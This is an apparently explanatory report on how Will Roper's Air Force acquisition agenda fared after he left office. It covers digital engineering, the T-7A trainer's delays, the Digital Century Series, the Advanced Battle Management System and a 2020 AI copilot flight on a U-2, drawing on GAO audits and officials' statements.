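# How Will Roper's Air Force Acquisition and AI Agenda Was Judged After He Left Office

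## What did Will Roper set out to change, and where did it stand when he left?

Will Roper was the US Air Force's assistant secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics from 2018 to January 2021. Acquisition is the Pentagon's word for developing and buying weapons. Roper oversaw more than 465 programs and more than $40 billion a year, according to Eddins's *Dr. Will Roper* in Airman Magazine. He had previously run the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office and, before that, was chief architect of the Missile Defense Agency. In office, he argued that the Air Force could field new weapons in years instead of decades by designing aircraft in linked computer models, updating their software continually and opening their designs to many suppliers. He also wanted a force that could use artificial intelligence in combat. His successors, chiefly Frank Kendall, Air Force Secretary from 2021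 to 2025, disputed a good deal of this, and much of that dispute is about what exactly Roper had promised.

### A new fighter once in a generation

Roper complained that the Air Force fielded new aircraft too slowly. In the 1950s it fielded six fighters from five manufacturers in about five years, the F-100 to F-106 "Century Series". The F-35 took 18 years from the first flight of its X-35 prototype until all three versions were ready for service. Breaking Defense reported that Roper made this comparison in an April 2019 talk, where he described the typical modern program as a slow advance on many fronts at once. The F-35 had to combine stealth with agility, carry new sensors and electronic warfare gear and, in one version, land vertically. The Century Series designers worked on a few problems, chiefly supersonic speed, in one aircraft after another. Roper conceded that some of the results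 were bad (Germans called the F-104 the "widowmaker") but said that enough of them worked.

Rare contests also changed how companies behaved. In *Disruptive Agility for a Disruptive World*, his September 2020 keynote to the Air Force Association, Roper called the result a "vicious circle". When a fighter contract comes up once in decades, losing can put a company out of business, so bidders spend their own money to win. The winner has to earn that money back from upkeep, so it makes sure nobody else can do the work. Upgrades then go to the same firm without competition. Roper said that 70 percent of program money was trapped in sustainment, the long-term upkeep of systems in service. More than a dozen companies built fighters in the 1950s, and by 2020 he counted three.

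### The three methods

In 2019 Roper told John Tirpak of Air Force Magazine that agile software, open architecture and digital engineering were a "holy trinity" of technologies that could break the circle. A year later he expanded the idea into a treatise modelled on the film *The Matrix*.

Agile software development means writing, testing and releasing code in short cycles, with user feedback throughout. In *There Is No Spoon*, Roper (2020) paired it with containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. Code that works in a container on a laptop should then work the same way on a jet. He even wrote that this removed the need for regression testing, the slow process of checking that an update has not broken something else.

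An open architecture is a design whose parts meet at standard interfaces, so that the government can buy a new radar or application from a firm that did not build the aircraft. Roper wanted the government to own those interfaces. The Pentagon had been asking for open designs since the 1990s with few successes, and Morgan Dwyer gave three reasons in *The Air Force Digital Century Series*, a 2019 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Engineers often give up some performance to keep interfaces standard, the government needs many more technical and legal staff to manage them, and contractors have to create designs that take away their own future profits.

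Digital engineering was the newest of the three. It means designing, testing and managing a system through linked computer models that all parties treat as the authoritative record. Roper called the links between models a digital thread. He defined a digital twin as a model of a single physical system, kept up to date with data from that system, though he and others also used the term for models of aircraft not yet built.

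Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Roper's NGAD Bombshell* (2020) gives the example of an engineer who deepens the wheel well, the bay that holds the landing gear in flight. If each team keeps its own model, the people working on neighbouring parts may not learn of the change until much later. If the models are linked, the software alerts the engineers to whatever else must change, and it can make some of those changes itself. It also alerts them if the aircraft's center of gravity shifts. The design models are also linked to models of production and maintenance, so the engineers can see how the deeper well affects assembly, cost and upkeep, and can drop the idea before anyone cuts metal.

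All of this depends on the models being right. Roper (2021) was fairly careful about this in *Bending the Spoon*, a guidebook he published in his last days in office. He wrote that digital engineering had to replace, automate or shorten real-world work to deserve the name, but that only test data could show whether a model was predictive, and that a new kind of weapon, such as a hypersonic missile, would still need ground and flight tests. He also called swapping physical work for virtual work a new risk, "potentially a big one". The keynote four months earlier was much less guarded and is harder to defend. "Learning curve is dead, integration is dead, flying before you buy is dead," he told the audience, adding only "if we choose it".

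### The trainer and the secret demonstrator

Roper's main example was the T-7A Red Hawk, a Boeing training jet. On 14 September 2020, Air Force Secretary Barbara Barrett announced the e-series, a label for digitally engineered systems, and the trainer became the eT-7A. According to the U.S. Air Force's *SECAF unveils new "eSeries" classification in nod to Department's digital future*, the jet had gone from computer screen to first flight in 36 months, with 80 percent fewer assembly hours and half the usual software development time. Roper said Boeing had built its first aircraft as if it were the hundredth. Boeing's chief engineer for the jet said the parts fitted together without shims, the thin pieces of material used to fill gaps in an airframe.

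The 36 months ended with the first flight of a demonstrator that Boeing had built to win the competition. Barrett gave the "e" prefix only to the two demonstrators, and the production aircraft, which later ran years late, was to be called the T-7A. *Bending the Spoon* restated the claim as "designed and built in just 36 months", which a reader could easily take to mean the finished trainer. The jet was also only a partial test of the three methods. By Roper's own checklist, its software was not fully containerized, and the data rights he listed covered only the interfaces of its training system.

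Richard Aboulafia, an aerospace analyst at the Teal Group, raised a more basic objection. He told Air Force Times (2019) that a simple trainer did not prove that the same techniques would work for an advanced stealthy fighter. Roper answered with a surprise announcement in the September 2020 keynote. He said Next Generation Air Dominance (NGAD), the program to replace the F-22 fighter, had come so far that "the full-scale flight demonstrator has already flown in the ...". He added that it had "broken a lot of records in the doing."

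Roper did not say when the demonstrator flew, who built it or which records it broke. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that industry observers guessed the records had more to do with quick contracting and prototyping than with performance in the air. It was also unclear whether the aircraft carried all of NGAD's planned technologies or just one or two. Roper told reporters that he had spent months nodding along to people who thought digital methods were fine for a trainer but useless for a warplane, even though he knew the demonstrator was flying. The flight counted against the doubters because it put an advanced aircraft in the air. But the aircraft was another demonstrator, and outsiders could not check how much digital engineering had sped up its development.

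By January 2021 Roper had extended the e-series label to NGAD, new wings for the A-10 attack jet, new engines for the B-52 bomber and the Ground Based Strategic Deterrent, a new nuclear missile. He credited all of them with "paradigm-shifting performance". The missile had entered its engineering phase only in September 2020.

### The Digital Century Series

The most radical part of the agenda was the Digital Century Series, a plan to use these methods to buy small batches of new fighter designs every few years instead of one type for decades. As Roper described it to Air Force Times, the service would pay at least two companies to design a fighter and model its whole life, from production line to repair depot. One company would win an order and build about 24 aircraft a year, with options up to perhaps 72, roughly a wing, while the others designed the next fighter. Companies would earn their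 profit from design, and losing one competition would not ruin them. An adversary would never be sure what the next aircraft could do. The Air Force opened an office to carry out the plan on 2 October 2019, according to Pryce's *US fighter procurement*.

Buying aircraft in small batches costs more, because the Air Force pays for design repeatedly and loses bulk discounts. Roper argued that it could recover the money by retiring aircraft early. He had suggested designing jets for 6,000 flight hours instead of 20,000, which would allow lighter testing and avoid deep overhauls. In his treatise, he based the argument on upkeep costs, which he wrote grow by 3 to 7 percent a year once an aircraft is more than 15 years old. After another 15 years of that growth, yearly upkeep would cost about 1.6 to 2.8 times as much.

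His worked example is a force with 150 aircraft available for missions. The Air Force buys 87 aircraft of a new design every eight years, retires each at 18, and pays three companies to design every new batch. He compared this with a digitally engineered fighter bought the traditional way and kept for 30 years:

| Type of cost | Change under the Digital Century Series |
|---|---|
| Research, development and testing | +17% |
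| Production | +28% |
| Modernization | −75% |
| Sustainment | −48% |
| Total cost of ownership | about equal |

So in his chosen example the plan saved nothing over that baseline, which he put 10 percent below the cost of a fighter bought without digital engineering. For the same money, the Air Force would get a fleet of half the average age and a competition every eight years. Ten-year cycles and more reuse of earlier designs would bring the total down by another 10 percent or so. Roper called the percentages notional, and they had changed since a draft a few weeks earlier, which had 75 aircraft of each type and an 81 percent saving on modifications.

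The weak point is timing, because the extra spending comes first and the savings follow only if the Air Force retires its aircraft on schedule. Dwyer warned in the CSIS brief that the Air Force might never recover the higher early costs, partly because small fleets cost more per aircraft to maintain. She also thought the scheme depended on a strict timetable, since companies would accept lower maintenance profits only if the next contract was never more than a few years away, and budget cuts usually stretch schedules. Aboulafia worried instead that a stream of new airframes would use up the money for radars, weapons and communications, which account for much of a fighter's value.

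### Preparing for AI

Roper's plans for AI started with the Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS), which was originally meant to replace the E-8C JSTARS, an old radar and command plane. Under Roper it became an effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons through a shared data network, which he called the "Internet of Military Things". He cared most about linking each device to the cloud, where the data would be stored and AI could work on them. In a trial on 3 September 2020, the network combined tracks of a mock cruise missile from several sensors and passed them to a gun that shot the missile down. Roper said he feared machine-to-machine decision-making more than any other battlefield technology because nobody knew where it would lead, but he thought fighting without it would be worse.

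Skyborg was the counterpart for drones. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, built a modular autonomy core that could move from one type of aircraft to another, instead of writing new software for each. AFRL (2022) noted that this work later informed the software program for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fight alongside crewed fighters. Air Force policy kept people responsible for lethal decisions.

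The public showpiece came on 15 December 2020, when an algorithm called ARTUµ flew on a U-2 spy plane in California. Air Force researchers had adapted it from µZero, a program that learns games such as chess and Go without being told the rules, and trained it on more than half a million simulated runs. The mission was reconnaissance during a simulated missile strike. ARTUµ used the radar to look for enemy launchers, but the pilot also needed it to watch for hostile aircraft. ARTUµ decided which task the radar was used for, and the pilot could not overrule it. According to the U.S. Air Force's *AI Copilot*, ARTUµ was also responsible for "tactical navigation".

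ARTUµ controlled a sensor while the pilot flew the aircraft, and the designers had switched off its access to the plane's other subsystems. Roper announced that the AI had served as "mission commander". The pilot called its role "very narrow" and considered himself "still very much the pilot in command" (The War Zone, *Artificial Intelligence Takes Control Of A U-2 Spy Plane's Sensors*, 2020). The flight alarmed opponents of "killer robots", Fortune (2020) reported, though ARTUµ had no weapon to fire. The demonstration was real but small, with one sensor, one scripted scenario and a computer-run opponent.

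### January 2021

Six days after the U-2 flight, Congress published its defense spending bill for fiscal 2021. ABMS got $159 million of the $302 million requested, a cut of 47 percent. Lawmakers cut $50 million for growth they thought unjustified, $23 million for trials they thought the Air Force wanted to fund too early and $15 million for poor paperwork, according to Sirota (2020), in *Defense spending bill slashes ABMS budget nearly in half*. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, had criticized the program's planning earlier that year. ABMS still got slightly more than the previous year's $144 million, but the Air Force had been counting on $591 million for the year after. NGAD was cut less, losing 13 percent of a request of about $1.04 billion, according to Albon (2020), in *Appropriators cut $140 million from NGAD in FY-21*. The House had wanted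 to cut $507 million.

Todd Harrison, who directed defense budget analysis at CSIS, took the cuts as a sign that both programs were "in trouble". He told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*The Great Experimenter*, 2021) that much of the intent was sound, including the wider use of digital engineering and the attempt to break suppliers' hold on upgrades. He faulted the details of implementation and how the Air Force had explained the analysis behind its decisions.

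Roper partly blamed the pandemic, because most of what he wanted to show lawmakers about NGAD was secret and it had become hard to get them into a secure room. He also argued that they did not have to believe in the Digital Century Series to fund NGAD, because if the approach was wrong, the program would start missing its deliveries long before the Air Force began alternating between manufacturers.

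Congress had meanwhile passed a separate defense law with minimum fleet sizes that kept the Air Force from retiring several older aircraft. The plan relied on early retirements to fund itself, so this was arguably a worse sign than the budget cut. On 14 January, having already offered his resignation ahead of Joe Biden's inauguration, Roper admitted that the service had been "a little guilty of just arguing 'we need to retire'", according to Host's *US Air Force's Roper says service should better sell modernisation technologies*. He said it also had to show lawmakers how much the old aircraft were costing and why the new methods would make their replacements easier to build.

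## Did digital engineering deliver what he promised?

On 22 May 2023, at the Defense Writers Group, a forum at George Washington University, a reporter reminded Frank Kendall that the T-7A had come with promises of billions of dollars in savings and was now running late. The reporter asked whether the Air Force had promised too much. "The short version is yes, it was over-hyped," Kendall replied, according to the group's transcript, *Secretary of the Air Force Frank Kendall* (2023).

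Kendall described the technology much as Roper did. He called linking models an important advance and said the handover from design to factory had become much more efficient. He also credited the methods with improving oversight. On NGAD, government engineers worked inside the bidders' design databases, with a separate team for each company to protect its intellectual property. They could look at the design itself instead of requesting piles of documents and waiting for them to arrive, as the government had done early in Kendall's career.

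Kendall estimated that digital engineering could save about 20 percent of cost and schedule. He said he had tried to get reasonable data, but called the figure his "best feel" and a "ballpark number", and admitted that the Air Force was still waiting for data on how much the methods would help. He also doubted that the service would get the full savings, because engineers who are given more time tend to run more design iterations.

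The 20 percent figure is higher than the one in Roper's own worked example for the Digital Century Series, where digital engineering took only 10 percent off the lifetime cost of a conventionally bought fighter. The two figures measure different things and both were guesses, but they don't suggest a huge disagreement. Kendall, who said of the improvement that "it's not factors," objected mainly to claims like the 80 percent cut in assembly hours that the Air Force had advertised for the eT-7A, which amounts to a factor of five.

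The other dispute was about testing. Kendall thought the Air Force could trust its models when a new design was close to an old one, but had to test a radically different design because engineers have less reason to trust models of things they have never built. He recalled companies telling him early in the F-35 program that their engineering was so good they no longer needed tests. He gave hypersonic weapons as an example of designs that needed testing, and said he was cautious about the B-21 bomber, which had not yet flown, for the same reason. Roper had agreed with him on this in his last guidebook, so Kendall's objection applies mainly to the September 2020 keynote.

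### The T-7A after its first flight

GAO's *Advanced Pilot Trainer* (2023), an audit of the trainer published four days before Kendall spoke, includes some findings in Roper's favor. Suppliers sent Boeing digitally engineered parts with the holes already drilled, so workers no longer had to drill by hand for tens of thousands of fasteners on each aircraft. Boeing told the auditors that this had cut assembly hours on the test aircraft by 80 percent and raised production quality by 50 percent, and it estimated that drilling mistakes had fallen by about 98 percent. These are the company's own figures, but Boeing had largely assembled the five test aircraft by February 2023, and program officials did not expect the remaining problems to force significant changes to the airframe. The digital claims look fairly sound on the shape and fit of the jet.

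The problems were elsewhere, and the worst was in the escape system. When a pilot ejects from a T-7A, an explosive cord blows a hole in the canopy, small rockets push the seat through it, and software controls when the parachute opens. Air Force rules allow at most a 5 percent chance of a moderate injury such as concussion. In tests before February 2023, engineers ejected instrumented dummies from a cockpit on a rail sled. The pressure from the cord was high enough to cause concussion in more than 20 percent of escapes. Large pieces of canopy also stuck to the dummies, and the parachute could open while the seat was badly aligned, which could injure or kill the pilot.

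A test in February 2023 with less explosive in the cord went better, but officials wanted at least seven more tests. Until they had enough evidence, the Air Force would not accept the five test aircraft or let its own pilots fly the jet. The Air Force first flew a production-representative T-7A on 28 June 2023, according to *T-7A Advanced Pilot Training (APT)*, a report by the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E. Boeing's two demonstrators had first flown in late 2016, six and a half years earlier.

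The flight software was also behind. Boeing planned to finish it by mid-2023, but Air Force software experts told GAO that it would probably need another five or six versions, each taking up to six months. Between October 2019 and February 2023, the demonstrators completed only 42 percent of 794 planned test flights because of weather, maintenance and operational problems. Boeing kept one flying with parts from the other. It was also building parts for production aircraft that the Air Force had not ordered, partly to keep its suppliers engaged, and might have to rework them if the design changed. GAO expected the delays to cost the Air Force nearly $1 billion, because it had to extend the life of its old T-38 trainers and train some pilots in fighters. An hour in an F-22 costs more than $85,000, compared with an expected cost of about $10,000 in a T-7A.

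GAO's finding that the T-7A trainer was nearly ten years late is unfair to Roper on its own. GAO measured the delay from a 2010 estimate that the aircraft would be ready in 2017, but the Air Force did not sign a contract with Boeing until September 2018. Under the schedule set that year, the first units were due to be able to use the T-7A, a milestone called initial operational capability, in March 2026. By 2023 that date had slipped ten months, to January 2027. Program officials thought even the new date was optimistic because Boeing's schedule left little or no room for failed tests.

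They were right. Boeing's 2023 schedule had developmental testing ending in August 2024. By 2026, the program expected to finish most of it by April 2028, more than three and a half years late, and the rest by May 2029, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). GAO attributed the latest delay to extra engineering analysis, software delays, and shortages of spare parts and maintenance staff. The program's estimated cost had risen 11 percent in a year, which officials blamed mostly on contract changes and inflation.

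The Air Force planned to approve low-rate production of the T-7A in April 2026, before it had fully qualified the escape system. Its program office told GAO it would buy the jets in phases, with checks before each batch, and that it saw little risk of having to redesign hardware. At the end of 2026, the T-7A still has well over a year of testing left.

### What the models could have caught

The T-7A is a fairly conventional jet, so Kendall was not quite right to cite it as a design too new for engineers to predict its behavior with digital models. Its hardest faults arose where engineers had poor data on a specific question, and an ordinary aircraft can have several such gaps in the data.

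The cockpit blast is the clearest case. Boeing and the Air Force told GAO that they had little test data and few methods for judging how a pressure wave in an enclosed space injures the brain. Without that data, nobody could have known whether a model was right. The flight software had a similar problem. The T-7A has to maneuver well at angles of up to 25 degrees to the oncoming air. At steep angles, especially at low speed, air flowed over the jet in unexpected ways and its wings moved when they should not have. A program engineer said that neither wind tunnels nor computer models predict this well. Flight tests revealed the fault, and engineers believed they could fix it in software.

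Linked models might have caught some of the other problems. The Air Force added concussion to its ejection standard in 2016, the year Boeing finished its demonstrators. If Boeing had tied its requirements to its design in the way Roper described, the change should have prompted a review of the canopy, where the cord was coiled directly over the pilot's head. The designers put it there to keep large chunks of canopy from hitting the pilot, but they could have reconsidered its placement years earlier. The Defense Contract Management Agency, which inspects weapons for the Pentagon, also counted more than 8,000 differences between the test aircraft and their contract specifications. An authoritative digital record is supposed to make such differences easy to spot.

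The parts list is the most awkward failure for Roper's agenda. By January 2023, more than three years after the deadline, Boeing had delivered only about a third of the list of parts that the Air Force needed to maintain the jet, with some of the information blacked out. Boeing said that some suppliers had not initially been under contract. The Air Force therefore lacked the shared record that digital engineering is supposed to provide, and it risked depending on Boeing for repairs, the kind of arrangement Roper had set out to end.

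The remaining troubles had little to do with modeling. Simulator projectors had dead pixels because the supplier had built the prototypes outside a dust-free room. DOT&E's *Advanced Pilot Training (APT)* also listed the lack of an automatic system to keep the jet from hitting the ground among the program's top problems, along with the oxygen supply and protection against cyberattack. Better models may help engineers design an oxygen system, but the Air Force still has to decide which safety equipment to ask for.

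### Roper blames the contract

Roper replied in an interview with Breaking Defense on 4 August 2023. By then the Air Force seemed to have given up on rapidly renewed NGAD designs, and he said it was no longer his place to judge. But he defended the T-7A, blaming its troubles on the fixed-price contract and calling the jet "a wonderful achievement in our first lesson on digital engineering". He said that someone had built and flown an aircraft in three years for the first time since 1958, and that the Air Force should now work out what had made that possible and what was holding up production.

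He had a point about the contract. It fixed prices for up to 473 aircraft and 120 simulators, so Boeing had to pay for most unexpected problems itself and had good reason to dispute whether each one needed fixing. GAO found that 15 months passed between two sled tests, partly because Boeing and the Air Force disagreed about how to apply the injury standard. Cooperation improved after the Air Force paid Boeing $9 million to study the escape system and run more tests. Roper bears little blame for the contract's terms. He headed acquisition when the Air Force awarded it, but officials had structured the program before he took the job.

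But the contract did not cause the blast pressure or the strange airflow. It also can't explain all of Boeing's losses, which had passed $1.1 billion by the time of the interview. Defense One (2023) reported that Boeing had underbid to win. A low price hurts only if the work costs more than the company expected, and if digital engineering had cut costs by the factors advertised in 2020, Boeing should have had more room for error. In its own filing, Boeing blamed negotiations with suppliers, inflation and design changes to solve technical problems, among other things. Better models might have reduced the design changes but would not have done much about inflation.

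The reply also doesn't correct the three-year figure, which is as misleading as it was in 2020 because it still describes the demonstrators. And Roper knew the contract's terms when he presented the jet as his main proof. "First lesson" is more accurate and much more modest than the description he used in office.

### Why aircraft are not racing cars

In November 2024 Roper gave a more useful explanation at an event recorded in CSIS's *The Past, Present, and Future of AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024). He had long admired Formula One teams, which design their cars in linked models and change them constantly. In 2023 he had told Breaking Defense that teams load their cars with hundreds of sensors and accept the extra weight because the data keep the models accurate. He said he would fit aircraft with as many sensors as he could. This partly answers Kendall's objection, because it treats real-world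 measurement as part of the method.

At CSIS, Roper explained why the Air Force had struggled to copy Formula One teams. A team more or less owns all its designs and keeps them on one network, with no secrecy levels. It certifies many things itself and is audited afterwards, but it still has to work hard to connect its tools. In military aviation, the main contractor and its suppliers bargain over what they will share. Companies must also give the government information to get anything certified, and classified data gets stuck at its own classification level. Roper said his pathfinder projects had run into these barriers and that no technical solution had existed at the time.

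The contrast is real, but it omits how often each side can check its models. A racing team measures its car on the track throughout the season, while the T-7A's engineers waited 15 months for their next sled test. Roper himself complained that Pentagon programs assume success. "That's the dumbest thing you can assume when you're creating something new," he told the audience. Boeing's T-7A schedule is an example, since it made hardly any allowance for a failed test.

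His remedy was to automate certification, starting with airworthiness, the government's judgment that an aircraft is safe to fly. At present, engineers write documents to show that a design meets each standard, and officials read and sign them. Roper wanted to turn every standard into software that checks the design model and returns a pass or a fail. He compared this to Google, which he said runs 150 million "unit tests", small automatic checks of individual pieces of code, so that it can change its software constantly. With these checks, a designer could find out how likely an aircraft was to pass before anyone built it. They would also make upgrades less daunting. Roper said some classified programs had gone a decade without adding new technology for fear of losing their certification.

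Roper has a financial interest in this idea. After leaving the Pentagon, he co-founded Istari Digital, where he is chief executive. The company sells software for linking engineering models and has backing from former Google chief Eric Schmidt. Roper told CSIS that he was trying to pass an airworthiness assessment digitally with the Air Force and Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works design group, but he did not report completing one.

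The T-7A gives some idea of the benefits and limits of automated checks. Code that fails any design with more than a 5 percent risk of concussion is easy to write, but to calculate that risk, the engineers would still have needed blast data that hardly existed. However, Boeing and the Air Force lost months arguing about how to apply the standard, and writing the check would have forced them to settle that first, which might have helped a good deal.

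### Few programs have really tried it

The wider record supports Roper's diagnosis better than his original promises. For its July 2026 assessment, GAO asked 48 weapon programs about their digital tools. Only four were developing or planning a digital twin that met GAO's standard, which requires automatic real-time updates. Two were in the Navy, one was in the Army, one was in the Space Force, and none were in the Air Force. Seven programs had or planned a full digital thread, including the Air Force's Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile.

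Programs told GAO about many of the barriers that Roper had described at CSIS, including proprietary data, models that would not connect across companies' systems, and secret networks with no outside link. They also complained about cost and a shortage of skilled staff, which he had said less about. NGAD suggests that the government can lower some of these barriers by arranging access from the start, since Kendall had seen government engineers working in the bidders' databases.

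The programs Roper singled out as digital pioneers have not gone much further than the rest. The T-7A uses a digital model, but its managers plan neither a digital twin nor a digital thread. Sentinel, formerly the Ground Based Strategic Deterrent missile, still had only plans for both, and its managers expected to have a formal plan for the thread by May 2027. They had completed about 18 percent of the software code and hoped to restart full development in December 2026. GAO also listed the B-52's new engines among the programs that could still benefit from digital engineering. The programs adopted so little digital engineering that it is hard to call these failures of the method, but the e-series label clearly implied more than the Air Force had in place.

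GAO wants the Pentagon to use more digital engineering tools. It argued that a digital twin and a digital thread could reduce the T-7A's risk from overlapping testing and production. Since December 2023, Pentagon policy has required new programs to use digital engineering unless they get an exception, while older programs may choose whether to use it. GAO's spending figures exclude classified programs, so the public record may miss some of the heaviest users, perhaps including NGAD.

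The speed figure that gets the most attention is GAO's 12-year average, which measures the time from the start of a major program to its initial operational capability across all the services. The headline of Peck (2026), *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule*, wrongly presents it as a delay. The 43 programs that had reached initial capability took 11 years on average, and 17 that had not yet done so were expected to take a little over 12. Six others had no current date, so GAO thought the average would probably rise.

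A 12-year average is still far slower than the pace Roper promised. But so few programs have fully adopted digital engineering that the average doesn't show whether it speeds up those that do. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published on 3 December 2026, repeated the 12-year figure and examined the services' latest plans to speed up acquisition. GAO found that the plans still did not fully commit to iterative development, in which a service fields a basic version early and improves it in short cycles, and that the services were hesitant to give managers full power to make trade-offs.

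## Why did the Air Force reshape his battle network?

The Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS) was Roper's boldest attempt at the iterative development that GAO recommends. But GAO was one of its first serious critics, because the Air Force had started building the network without deciding what the network had to do.

### From radar planes to a network for everything

The Air Force began planning ABMS in 2017 to replace the E-3 AWACS, which tracks planes in the air, though accounts often call it a successor to JSTARS. According to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2020), the plan grew after January 2018, when a new National Defense Strategy required the services to prepare to fight Russia or China inside heavily defended airspace, where large radar planes might not survive. In December 2018 the Air Force cancelled its program to renew the JSTARS fleet and gave that fleet's job to ABMS too.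 By April 2019 its leaders were telling Congress that ABMS would connect every sensor to every shooter on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. That November ABMS became the Air Force's contribution to Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), the Pentagon-wide effort to link the services.

Under Roper, the plan came to include radars, radios, data links, cheap drones and a "combat cloud", according to Aviation Week's *Kendall Previews New Modernization Agenda For U.S. Air Force*. But the Air Force never formally recorded the change of scope. Its only written requirements dated from 2018 and mostly described a replacement for AWACS.

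The Air Force put a chief architect, Preston Dunlap, in charge instead of a conventional program manager. It divided the work into 28 development areas. These included cloudONE, for storing and processing data at several levels of secrecy, and gatewayONE, for passing data between aircraft and other platforms. Contractors would work in bursts of four to six months, and the Air Force would test dozens of technologies together in live demonstrations called "on-ramps". It planned to field what worked and drop the rest. Frequent contests were supposed to attract companies that rarely worked for the Pentagon and keep any one company from monopolizing the program.

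At the first demonstration, in December 2019, 26 of 28 technologies worked, according to C4ISRNET's *Top Air Force general defends Advanced Battle Management System from critical report*. The Air Force had awarded about $8 million in contracts for gatewayONE, which was meant to connect several platforms through government-owned systems. But GAO found that the exercise moved some data and did not directly address that purpose. Officials told GAO that these early contracts were meant to show that the approach was feasible, and that they had not decided what would follow. Congressional committees kept objecting that the demonstrations had no defined route from a successful trial to a funded program.

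### An audit of a program without a plan

GAO published its audit in April 2020. It looked for a business case, meaning evidence that requirements, technology, cost and funding match before development starts, and found that ABMS lacked all four parts:

- The requirements were vague. The description of cloudONE, for example, gave no figures for storage, users or data speed.
- The Air Force had not listed the technologies it needed, so it could not tell whether they would be ready before the old radar planes retired in the 2030s.
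- It had requested nearly $500 million through fiscal 2021 without an overall cost estimate.
- It had not analyzed whether its future budgets could cover the program.

It was also unclear who was in charge. Dunlap could choose and fund projects, but no document specified whether he could redirect work that other program executives had started from their own budgets. GAO recommended a technology plan, a cost estimate and an affordability analysis, with quarterly updates to Congress on all three. It also recommended a written statement of who could make which decisions. The Pentagon accepted all four recommendations.

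GAO had in mind precedents such as the Future Combat System, a family of 18 crewed and uncrewed systems linked by a network, which was cancelled partly because its technologies were not ready in time. The Pentagon's cost assessment office thought ABMS was larger than any similar program it had studied and called it high-risk.

General David Goldfein, then the Air Force's chief of staff, replied that the auditors had not seen the December demonstration and were not cleared for the classified work, much of it in space. Marie Mak, the GAO director responsible for the audit, answered that her team understood the December exercise and had held many classified discussions, none of which changed the finding. Mak's answer is more convincing, because Air Force officials had themselves told GAO in December 2019 that no overall plan existed, which makes it very unlikely that the auditors missed a classified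 one.

Goldfein argued more persuasively that the Air Force was connecting new things every four months, a pace that was hard for anyone to capture in a report. Officials also argued that they could not estimate the cost of a system whose contents would keep changing. GAO answered that changing requirements call for more frequent estimates. This seems right, and it is compatible with short development cycles. Roper could have shown a rough figure, revised after each cycle, to the lawmakers who cut the program's fiscal 2021 budget.

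### Kendall asks for measurable gains

Kendall took the lawmakers' side soon after he became secretary in 2021. He said ABMS had to be "focused on achieving and fielding specific measurable improvements in operational outcomes". He also wanted to rely more on traditional contractors and federal laboratories and give Silicon Valley start-ups less priority. ABMS staff later built a model of the decisions commanders make in battle, used it to find gaps, and chose new work by how much it would help operations.

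The Air Force had already started to change course, partly under Roper. In November 2020 it made its Rapid Capabilities Office responsible for designing and buying ABMS. In January 2021, in one of his last acts in office, Roper delivered a strategy for Capability Release 1, a piece of equipment for the KC-46 tanker. The U.S. Air Force's *With its promise and performance confirmed, ABMS moves to a new phase* announced the move from experiments to buying equipment that May, three months before Kendall was sworn in. Dunlap's office kept running trials, which Breaking Defense reported were now called "Architecture Demonstration and Evaluation" events.

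The Air Force had also given up on the original purpose of ABMS. By 2021 it no longer planned to replace the E-3 with a distributed network and wanted to buy another radar plane, Boeing's E-7.

### A tanker and an air defense system

The Air Force intended Capability Release 1 to turn the tanker into a relay between F-35 fighters and command centers on the ground. It accounted for $147 million of the nearly $204 million requested for ABMS in fiscal 2022, according to Defense Daily's *USAF Looks to Airborne Edge Node as Leader for Fielding ABMS*. The plan at first also covered the F-22, since the two fighters cannot share data, partly because their communication systems differ.

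Kendall paused Capability Release 1 to review it, and the project then ran into technical trouble. The Air Force had hoped to equip its first tanker by late fiscal 2022, according to Aviation Today's *USAF Moving to Field KC-46A Communications "Backbone"* (2023). By January 2023 it had dropped the F-22 from the project, and problems with the F-35 data links had helped push delivery of two prototypes into fiscal 2024. Three months later, Boeing's *Delivering Data and Fuel to the Fight* (2023) described the company's work on the tanker as a "capability study". DOT&E later listed "Aerial Networking" among the main parts of ABMS but did not name Capability Release 1.

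Cloud-Based Command and Control (CBC2) did better. It is designed to replace the system that the United States and Canada use to watch for air attack on North America. In the old system, each air defense sector had its own radars and its own view of the sky. CBC2 can combine more than 750 radar feeds in one display, according to The War Zone's *North American Airspace Defense Getting Cloud-Based Backbone Next Month*. Each quarter, developers planned the next small software release using operators' feedback on the last one.

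GAO's *Battle Management* (2023), a follow-up audit published that January, found that planning for both projects had improved, but that the Air Force had allocated nearly $600 million to ABMS without delivering any new capability. GAO partly blamed repeated changes in plans and management, so the reshaping itself caused some of the delay. GAO was also concerned about CBC2 because the Air Force had promised an initial version by September but had not decided what that version would do. The Air Force's own cost estimators said this made it extremely difficult to judge what developers could deliver on schedule.

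CBC2 still arrived roughly on time. The Eastern Air Defense Sector began using an initial version in late 2023, and by September 2024 the Air Force had delivered it to every sector of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defense command, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force deploys cloud-based C2 capability to all NORAD air defense sectors* (2024). NORAD said operators would give feedback before "fully transitioning" from the old system. Even so, CBC2 is the best evidence in ABMS for Roper's method, because its developers worked out many of the details as they went. They also had a defined job, known users and an old system to replace, which the on-ramps had mostly lacked.

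### One office for more than 50 programs

In September 2022 the Air Force moved ABMS to a new program executive office for command, control, communications and battle management, under Brigadier General Luke Cropsey. This was the third change to the program's leadership structure since 2018. By March 2023 the service was describing ABMS as part of a wider DAF Battle Network, the Department of the Air Force's set of command, communications and data programs. The U.S. Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2023) gave Cropsey's office authority over technical architecture across the department, which Dunlap had not clearly held.

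The office later absorbed four existing divisions, and by September 2025 the network had more than 50 programs, according to Brown's *C3BM celebrates third year with innovation, integration*. So the Air Force kept Roper's view that the network had to reach well beyond one program, and gave a single executive direct control over many of the programs involved.

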